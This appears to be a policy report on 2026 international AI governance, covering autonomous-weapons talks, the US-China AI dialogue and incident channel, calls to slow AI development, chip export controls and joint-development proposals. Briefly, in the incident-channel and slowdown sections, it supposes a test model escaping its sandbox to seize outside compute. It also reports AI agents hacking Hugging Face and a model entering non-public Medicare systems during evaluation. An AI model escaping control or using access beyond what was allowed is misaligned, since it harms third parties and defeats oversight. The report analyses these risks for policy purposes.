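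Military strength does not fully predict a state's position. France has nuclear weapons and a large arms industry, yet it told the September meeting that the next mandate could be for negotiations. Still, the main opponents are important military powers. Lex International, which funds work on international law, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

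These states would give up more under a ban than most of its supporters, many of which have no such weapons. Autonomy is also most useful against an enemy that is good at jamming. Compliance is hard to verify, so each of these states has reason to fear that its rivals would cheat. India also worries that stigmatising the technology would impede legitimate research.

Opponents of a treaty argue that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. An army may attack only military targets, may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and must take precautions to avoid such harm. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians breaks the law whether or not the weapon is autonomous. This argument is correct, and treaty supporters do not deny it.

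Supporters of a specific ban reply that general rules leave each army to judge its own weapons. Austria warned the September meeting about a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law, since the machine would have to recognise soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. Under the general rules, somebody has to prove a violation for each weapon and attack. A specific ban would settle the question in advance, as the 1995 protocol did for blinding lasers even though the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Humanitarian law also places duties on people and states, and if a drone hits a bus that nobody selected, a prosecutor may struggle to prove that anyone intended the strike.

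The supporters have the better argument on anti-personnel weapons, because a clear ban would leave little room for interpretation. But a treaty that defined human control in general with words like "context-appropriate" would leave armies nearly as free as they are now.

The United States, India, Israel and Turkey may fear that a binding treaty, even one that only repeated existing duties, would commit them to rules they have never accepted. None of them is a party to Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main modern treaty on protecting civilians in war. Turkey's statement in September suggests this concern, since it insisted that wherever the report used the word "must", it reflected only the duties each state already had.

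Supporters of binding rules could go ahead without the opponents. Stop Killer Robots (2026) notes that under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol, to which every state is invited. That takes 65 of the 128 parties, and Human Rights Watch counted 70 that favoured negotiations in September. The General Assembly could also start talks by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Some supporters, including South Africa, oppose moving the talks out of the CCW because they fear losing the major powers. A treaty without those powers might still make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but its members could leave when they felt threatened. Five of Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

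## Talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China develop nearly all of the most capable AI models, so an agreement between them would cover most of them even if no other state joined. Their officials first met to discuss AI in 2024. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. Both governments have confirmed that those summits produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. American officials have also reported guardrails and an understanding on military AI, which the official Chinese accounts do not mention.

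### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they announced no agreement and held no second round while Biden was president.

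In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. What the leaders affirmed in Lima was not legally binding, and they did not sign a joint document, but each government included the commitment in its own account of the meeting, in nearly the same words.

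The commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. If an AI system analysing satellite data wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president would still make the decision, but with only minutes to do so and little means of checking the report. Neither government can verify the other's compliance. The statement probably didn't require either government to change its plans, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but each can now quote the other's published words back to it.

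### Beijing, May 2026

The United States and China described the next step on AI differently after Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol for AI safety and said the United States could have this conversation because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the Chinese version, which is that the leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. A protocol normally means a set of agreed procedures, whereas a dialogue can be just a series of meetings.

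The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, its official list of results, covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, rare earths, and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The leaders may still have agreed on something, since the talks on AI went ahead four months later. The document's title refers to deals for American workers, farmers and industry, and the White House may not have wanted to advertise a conversation about AI risks.

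Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity". Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but Washington presented a package of deals and Beijing presented a doctrine for the relationship. Analysts at Fudan University (2026) were more hopeful about AI. They thought the summit had helped bring the subject into a more pragmatic framework, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

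By July the two governments were planning talks for September, before Xi's visit to the United States. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, described them as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration. Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation, but that the governments had not yet settled the dates, the other participants or the agenda.

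### Washington, September 2026

The first dialogue took place in the United States just before Xi arrived. China's commerce ministry said it was part of the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent focused on creating an incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

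Moving AI into the trade talks puts it before officials who meet often and have both presidents' attention, whereas the Geneva talks of 2024 had no second round. But it also lets either side bargain with AI safety for concessions on tariffs or soybeans, and a breakdown over trade could stop the AI talks too. Trade officials are also an odd choice to run an emergency channel, which would need people who understand AI models and can reach the armed forces quickly.

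On 24 September, the morning of his talks with Xi, Trump said he expected no moves towards AI guardrails and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). He added that China took the same position. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that this contrasted with what Trump's own officials had been discussing.

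Xi put more emphasis on cooperation. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries might compete on AI but could cooperate even more, and should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". That sounds like a complaint about export controls. He also wanted them to continue their dialogue, prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. But the ministry's account includes no proposal to limit AI development, so Trump may have been right that neither government was asking for limits.

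The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September, in another *Fact Sheet* (2026). Berkowitz lists three that concern AI:

- The two sides would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI.
- They would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November.
- They would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

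The Chinese version came the next day. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. It omits the first item in the American version. The other items match so closely that the negotiators had probably agreed on their wording.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York nine days before the third summit, Bessent said Washington expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) adds that either country would be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving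 its own models. China's published summary of the dialogue did not include testing before release.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit, and had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran as well as AI. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its chip restrictions and *Qiushi* had printed its warning about an intelligence explosion.

Trump reported afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on joint guardrails, although he had rejected new ones in September. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also discussed superintelligence but did not specifically define it. On the same day, Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*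 (2026). He has not published a list of the guardrails, and they may consist only of the September agreements and the military understanding that Bessent described the next day.

Bessent gave that description on CNBC on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

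These versions would have different effects. The Phalanx gun on American ships, for instance, might violate a rule about "any" military decision but not one about "major" operations. Bessent did not explain whether "major" would cover a drone attack on a single ship or a hack that disabled a power grid. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who spent only seconds approving each target would still be involved.

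Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the guardrails or the military understanding. In that account, Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". According to EconoTimes, China's foreign ministry said that Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the ministry did not describe any safety mechanism.

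Xi may have said only what Xinhua reported, and the Americans may have taken a general remark about human control as a promise about military operations. Alternatively, he may have agreed to more and preferred not to publicise it. The first explanation seems more likely, because China published the nuclear commitment in 2024 and regularly endorses human control, so it had little reason to hide a similar promise. Even if Xi agreed, a treasury secretary's television interview could hardly bind either country. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

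Trump and Xi also held a summit with Vladimir Putin while in Shenzhen. EconoTimes's summary of the resulting declaration covers nuclear risk and fuel supplies but does not mention AI. Russia remains outside the dialogue and the incident channel, which include only the United States and China.

### What each side has confirmed

The table compares the main claims about the three summits:

| Claim | American side | Chinese side |
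|---|---|---|
| May: the governments will discuss AI safety | A "protocol", according to Bessent; absent from the White House fact sheet | An intergovernmental dialogue |
| September: a dialogue on risks and benefits | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| September: an incident channel | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| September: both will use the term "super intelligence" | Stated by the White House | Absent from the official announcement |
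| November: joint guardrails | Stated by Trump | Absent from Xinhua's account |
| November: humans involved in major military operations | Stated by Bessent | Absent from Xinhua's account, which has only a general call for human control |

The difference over naming continued after September. Bessent spoke in New York about a dialogue on "superintelligence", but Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported for Xinhua that he had described one on "artificial intelligence". Chinese official media therefore did not adopt the term that the White House said both sides had agreed to use. The foreign ministry used it after Shenzhen, but only when reporting what Trump had said.

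This probably makes little practical difference now, but it could matter if the two governments wrote a more detailed agreement. A Chinese official who read "SI" in the usual technical sense could think an American promise about it excluded every model already in use, while an American official who followed the White House's usage could think the promise covered a chatbot. Listing the systems and events the agreement covered would solve the problem, whichever name the two sides used.

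### Whether the dialogue met in November

Both governments had promised to hold another round of the dialogue in November. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, they had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of early December, neither appears to have published a date, a list of participants or a summary, so it is unclear whether the round took place.

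The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it within a week, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The lack of a similar announcement about AI suggests that the AI round was late or that the two governments counted the leaders' conversation in its place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which fits the second explanation. Officials could also have met in secret, but that seems unlikely because they had publicised the September round.

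If the leaders' meeting did replace the November round, the two governments lost their chance to discuss details. The presidents could not have compared methods for testing models in an hour that also had to cover subjects such as Taiwan and soybeans.

### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model and the model escapes its test environment. It breaks into outside computers to get more processing power, including some that belong to a Chinese port. The port's security staff see a skilled intrusion from American addresses and can't tell whether a program has run out of control or American intelligence has attacked them. Washington could tell Beijing that the model is American and that nobody ordered the intrusion, and list the addresses the model is using. If that message arrived within an hour, China could block the model and would have less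 reason to retaliate, but after four days it would look like an excuse.

Something similar has already happened to Australia. EconoTimes reports that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. Australia, an American ally, was unlikely to mistake this for an act of war.

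For a channel to help in such a case, both sides have to settle four things in advance: which events trigger a message, who sends and receives it, how quickly they must act, and what each side does next. The United States and the Soviet Union settled much of this for nuclear accidents, though it took them several years. The AI arrangements are much less clear:

| | American-Soviet nuclear arrangements | American-Chinese AI channel |
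|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation and a risk of war (1971) | "Serious incidents", with no published threshold |
| Staff | Operators on duty day and night (from 1963) | Unpublished |
| Response time | Immediate notice (1971) | "Prompt" notice, according to Bessent |
| Follow-up | The weapon's owner must try to make it harmless or destroy it (1971) | Unpublished |

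The hotline between Washington and Moscow dates from June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous autumn, messages between the two capitals had sometimes taken many hours to arrive. The "red telephone" was a teleprinter, which gave both sides a written text and time to translate it. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israel attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the line that American aircraft were heading to the ship only to investigate. A channel for AI incidents would similarly let one side explain an alarming event before the other drew its own conclusion.

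Defining which events should trigger a report is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Both sides would want to hear about an escaped model that had reached their networks, but it is less clear whether they should report an escape that a company contained within minutes. Reporting it would reveal what the model could do, and keeping quiet could look like concealment if the news came out later.

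If thieves copied the weights of an unreleased American model, they could use it against Chinese targets, so Beijing would have good reason to want a warning. However, American investigators might suspect that China was behind the theft, and if they were right, a warning would alert the thieves that it had been discovered. The company also could not undo the leak by switching off its own copy, whereas the owner of a nuclear weapon can usually secure or destroy it.

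Open-weight models complicate this further. Bessent spoke of each country reporting incidents that involve its own models. But the attackers who breached South Korean banks in the autumn, for example, may have run their DeepSeek model on computers that no Chinese company or official could monitor. Beijing might learn of such an attack from the news, and it is unclear from the published terms whether it would have to report it.

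Staffing matters because a company usually knows about an incident before its government does. An alert has to pass from an engineer to a company executive, then to an official in one capital and a duty officer in the other. If the official needs permission from the president's office at each step, the alert could easily take a day to arrive. The people at both ends also need enough technical knowledge to distinguish a dangerous event from a minor one, and enough authority to respond.

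China and the United States have had trouble with crisis calls before. When an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter jet in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments could have talked on existing lines both times. A new channel will therefore be of little use unless both governments instruct someone to answer during a crisis, when leaders may want to show anger by refusing to talk.

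The governments may have settled some of these points privately, and they have good reasons to keep a duty officer's name or a technical address secret. But they could publish a general definition of a serious incident, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1971, without revealing much.

### A foundation or an empty frame

Analysts disagree more about the value of what the two governments have agreed than about its content. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. On this view, the dialogue is useful even without rules, because officials who have already compared test methods will understand each other more easily in an emergency. Trump accepted the channel even though he has often described AI as a race to beat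 China. Berkowitz thinks that by making the deal, the two countries acknowledged that they are serious competition for each other.

Christopher LaRoche, writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considers crisis contacts valuable but the present arrangement incomplete. According to EconoTimes, he argues that the two governments still lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack even with the channel in place.

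The 2015 understanding between Barack Obama and Xi on cybersecurity gives some support to both views. It contained a specific commitment not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. It also came with a hotline and a regular dialogue, which met several times over the next year or so. Security companies saw less Chinese hacking for commercial secrets, though the decline had begun before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Private companies could look for violations of the 2015 commitment, but the AI talks have not produced a public commitment that outsiders could check in the same way.

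The sceptics therefore have the better case, judging by what exists so far. Both governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they have published no limits on what they may build and no definition of what they must report. Still, both sides have confirmed two agreements, which is more than the Geneva talks achieved, and the next steps would take little effort. The governments could name the offices at each end of the channel, agree on a few example incidents and run a drill with an imaginary runaway model.

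Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce will probably be left to that meeting. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng, so trade may leave little time for AI. The military understanding would need little time, however. In Lima, each government published one sentence on nuclear weapons in its own account of the meeting, and Trump and Xi could do the same in Miami for AI in major military operations.

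## The 2026 call to slow AI development and the dispute over chips

While the American and Chinese governments were arranging talks, some of the people who build advanced AI asked for limits that neither government had proposed. In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways to slow AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an actual slowdown and, in the same essay, urged the US government to keep advanced chips away from China. A Chinese state newspaper then dismissed his plan as an attempt to hold China back.

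### The July letter

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. An early version had 1,171 signatories, and 1,324 people had signed by the time the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow all of them together.

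The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one. The next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI went a little further and said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

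Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and suggested this might reflect the political setting. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models under few rules. Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had been forced to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The US government could therefore hold back a finished American model, but doing so did not slow the training of new ones or affect foreign developers.

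The statement doesn't mention China or chips, so a foreign government could have supported it at little cost.

### A slowdown that keeps the lead

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Amodei published his essay four days later.

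Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly behaved, could take over the entire internet. His plan has three parts:

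- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

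Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well, but he did not ask companies to stop training models. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he also wanted the US government to keep "powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment" from China, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies that use foreign data centres remotely. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

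The two requests are consistent if a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei believes. The United States could then slow down only while it stayed ahead, so a longer lead would allow a longer slowdown. Suppose American models are seven months ahead, which is Epoch AI's average, and Chinese developers keep to their current pace. If American companies stopped completely, China would catch up in seven months. If they worked at half speed, China would catch up in 14 months, but the Americans would have made seven months' progress by then, so the delay to their own AI would still be seven months. The total delay can't exceed the lead, however the slowdown is spread out. An extra year or two would require a lead of 12 to 24 months, or a Chinese slowdown as well.

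This calculation assumes that Chinese companies don't depend on copying American models. mtslive's *America First* raises the possibility that, if they do, the United States could gain more time by slowing down alone. It would then need Beijing's consent less.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The second question is the harder one for Amodei's plan, because if China feared an American lead as much as Amodei fears a Chinese one, a wider gap would give it more reason to race.

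Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Other American reactions were hostile, for opposite reasons. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sums up the hawkish objection in its title. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) doubted that the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. Donald Trump dismissed the calls, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei was therefore asking for a policy his own government had rejected, although Beijing could still take his words as a sign of what powerful Americans wanted.

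### Who in China said what

Several Chinese bodies spoke about American AI policy that week, and some Western reports ran their statements together.

| Body | Date | Subject | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Ministry | 9 September | American accusations of distillation | Washington wants "technological hegemony"; China will retaliate if it acts against Chinese companies |
| *Global Times* editorial | 13 September | Amodei's essay | A "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's AI |
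| *Global Times* news report | 14 September | Amodei's essay | Three Chinese researchers criticise it |
| Foreign Ministry | 14 September | Calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk | "Fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" harm AI governance |

Stan is almost certainly mistaken in presenting the remark about hegemony as the Commerce Ministry's verdict on Amodei's essay. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) contains nearly the same words in a statement the ministry made three days before the essay was published. The ministry was answering an advisory from several US agencies, as Chen and Li also reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). In the same statement, it offered "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States on AI. It does not appear to have replied to the essay.

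When a Reuters journalist asked about the three executives, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun briefly called for "open and inclusive" development and then criticised fear-mongering. He mentioned neither chips nor slower development, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026), so China's government did not formally reject a slowdown. The same transcript describes Xi Jinping's proposal, made at a BRICS summit that weekend, for an initiative on open-source AI, which would appeal to countries that feared losing access to American models.

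The *Global Times*, a state-backed tabloid, was much more hostile. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the newspaper's editorial claimed that the essay's true aim was to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Yet the newspaper also treated loss of control of AI as a real danger, arguing that excluding China would increase the risk.

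People's Daily Online reprinted the news report in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). In it, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang said it was contradictory to ask for both China's cooperation and restrictions on its chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Anthropic wanted protection from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who had once worked with Amodei, thought AI companies gained status and value by presenting themselves as "strategic infrastructure", but he also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

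Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, as its American critics also noted, but a measure can be justified even if a company gains from it. Xiang's point is more damaging because, even if Amodei was sincere, he was asking China to join a slowdown that he hoped would leave it further behind.

### Amodei's terms for a pause

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* at the end of November. He still wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he praised the White House for agreeing to the incident channel. Most of the essay concerns American law. He proposed risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement and a general pacing of the frontier. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six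 weeks.

Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build advanced AI before democracies do. A week later he sounded more open to one. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted it would last. He preferred a mix of measures, including national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation. Kowalski's *Amodei Backs an AI Pause Only if China Joins* (2026) describes the condition more firmly.

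These statements are compatible, since China could not overtake the United States during a halt that both countries observed. But Amodei does not appear to have published terms for a halt, such as how long it would last or whether China would get access to more chips in return.

### What the export controls cover

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time the US Commerce Department normally refused it. The controls also cover fast memory for AI chips, the machines and software for making advanced chips, and work by Americans at Chinese factories that produce them. They apply to many chips that foreign companies make with American technology. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of their own chipmaking machines.

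The rules rate a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The strictest controls have applied since 2023 to chips that score 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

or more than three times the limit. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market, and it scores about 2,400.

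Washington has since tightened and loosened the controls several times. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, but not its newer Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent. Under a rule of January 2026, officials consider each application on its merits, and Nvidia may ship to China no more than about half the H200 computing power it sells in the United States. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, his administration tightened the chip restrictions again.

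China's best means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors, missiles and chip-making machines. It refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's supply. The two governments used chips and rare earths against each other throughout 2025:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and stops H20 sales | Requires licences to export seven rare earths, in reply to the tariffs |
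| May to July 2025 | Restricts chip-design software, then lifts the restriction | Agrees to speed up rare-earth licences |
| September and October 2025 | Extends its export blacklist to companies that listed firms own by half or more | Extends its rare-earth controls to some goods made abroad |
| 30 October 2025 | Agrees to suspend the blacklist extension for a year | Agrees to suspend the October controls for a year |

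China's October 2025 rules were aimed partly at AI. Officials would have reviewed each sale of rare earths for making advanced chips or for research on AI with possible military uses. Once the trade truce expires in January, both governments may be freer to use such measures again.

### Whether controls make an agreement more likely

Supporters of the controls can argue that they help to bring about limits on AI:

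1. China can't yet make enough advanced chips for all the AI it wants to train and run.
2. The United States and its allies decide whether China can buy the rest.
3. They can offer chips in return for limits on AI, and withhold them again if China breaks its word.
4. If China has few chips that outsiders don't know about, it has less hardware with which to cheat.

China is short of chips, but its government has not always wanted companies to buy the ones Washington offered. In 2025 it discouraged them from buying the H20. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told to keep out the H200, and later that month that the government had approved a first batch. Chinese leaders apparently want foreign chips but also want to protect the market for Chinese ones, so Washington has less bargaining power than the shortage alone would suggest.

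The United States has traded chip controls for money and for rare earths, but as far as the public record shows, it has not offered to relax them in return for a limit on AI development. The 2025 deal over chip-design software shows that the United States and China can bargain over export controls, and that China can use its own controls to force concessions. Each time Washington relaxes the rules for some other reason, it has less left to offer for an AI agreement. But if Washington will never lift the controls, as in Amodei's position, they can slow China but give it no reason to sign an agreement.

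It is also uncertain whether controls would make cheating harder. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Licensed sellers have to know who is buying, and smugglers do not report their customers, so an inspector might get a more complete list of Chinese chips from a limited legal trade than from a ban that many buyers evaded. That would be a reason to license some sales and record them carefully, though China would also have more chips for inspectors to count.

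Critics of the controls think they make an agreement less likely:

1. Americans who ask China to slow down also ask Washington to keep it behind.
2. Chinese officials conclude that safety is a pretext and pay less attention to the warnings.
3. Chinese people who do fear losing control of AI find it harder to argue for limits, because the limits look like an American demand.
4. Chinese chipmakers gain customers who can no longer buy from Nvidia, and in time Washington has less to withhold.

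The *Global Times* editorial shows that Chinese state media use the pretext argument, but they might have made it without any controls. A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, is better evidence because he was writing for himself. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post, which went viral in September. Liu described AI development as a "cruel arms race" that he had no choice but to join, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI openly and cheaply. An engineer with his worries might support a slowdown, but he saw its most prominent advocate as a threat. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes a similar reaction in government. She thinks Beijing finds it ironic that Washington asks for cooperation while limiting the compute it would need (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

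This distrust has not stopped the two governments from talking. China agreed to the incident channel less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, and *Qiushi* printed its warning about human survival on the same day that Washington tightened the chip rules in November. But neither step restricted Chinese companies. Distrust would be a bigger obstacle in negotiations over limits, because China would have to believe that the United States was not simply protecting its lead.

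The controls have probably sped up China's chip industry, which won a record share of shipments in 2025, but the size of the effect is hard to measure. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main AI chip controls, and it continued to favour domestic chips when Washington relaxed the rules. Lifting the controls therefore probably would not end the drive for self-sufficiency, but it would let Chinese AI companies buy better chips in the meantime and would move some of the money that now goes to Huawei to Nvidia.

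The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the assumption, common among American policymakers, that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. Policymakers who believe this will not trade chips for safety, because they would be giving a rival the means to win. Chinese leaders who believed it would not accept a freeze that left them behind. Anyone who fears losing control of AI more than losing the race has a reason to make the trade.

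So far, there is better evidence that chip controls can slow China than that they can win its agreement. Washington could test whether the controls are useful in bargaining by making a specific offer, such as allowing China a fixed number of recorded H200s each year as long as both countries keep their training runs below an agreed size. Neither government appears to have publicly proposed anything like this.

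## Proposals for states to build advanced AI together

The main argument for joint development is that if the United States and China owned the leading AI system together, neither would have to fear the other's lead, and they would have less reason to fight over chips. No such project exists. The joint AI projects governments have funded so far bring together allies, mostly to catch up with American and Chinese companies.

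Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative working note from a research organisation, compares a project overseen by several governments with the alternatives. It argues that a project run by the US government alone would make it easier for one leader to use AI to seize lasting power. A joint project with a monopoly could pause for a few months if a model looked dangerous, which competing companies can't safely do. The drawbacks of a joint project are slower decisions, more people with access to secrets, and a great deal of power in one institution. The note recommends a coalition of democracies over a UN project, which would require more concessions to authoritarian states and could stall in the Security Council. This would leave China, the rival whose absence matters most, out of the founding group.

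### Three designs

| | CERN for AI (2025) | MAGIC (2023) | Intelsat for AGI (2026 terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the model | A board of member governments | The consortium; voting rules left open | Member governments, with 52 per cent of votes for the United States |
| Where the compute is | A central site and hubs across Europe, which members and partners fund | One secure site, which members fund | Founding countries, half of it in the United States |
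| Who benefits | Users of open or licensed models; members might share later revenue | All signatories | Shareholders, and countries that keep to the training limit |
| What happens to companies | They advise, buy licences and may compete | They may not train above a compute cap | They build the model under contract and may buy shares without votes |

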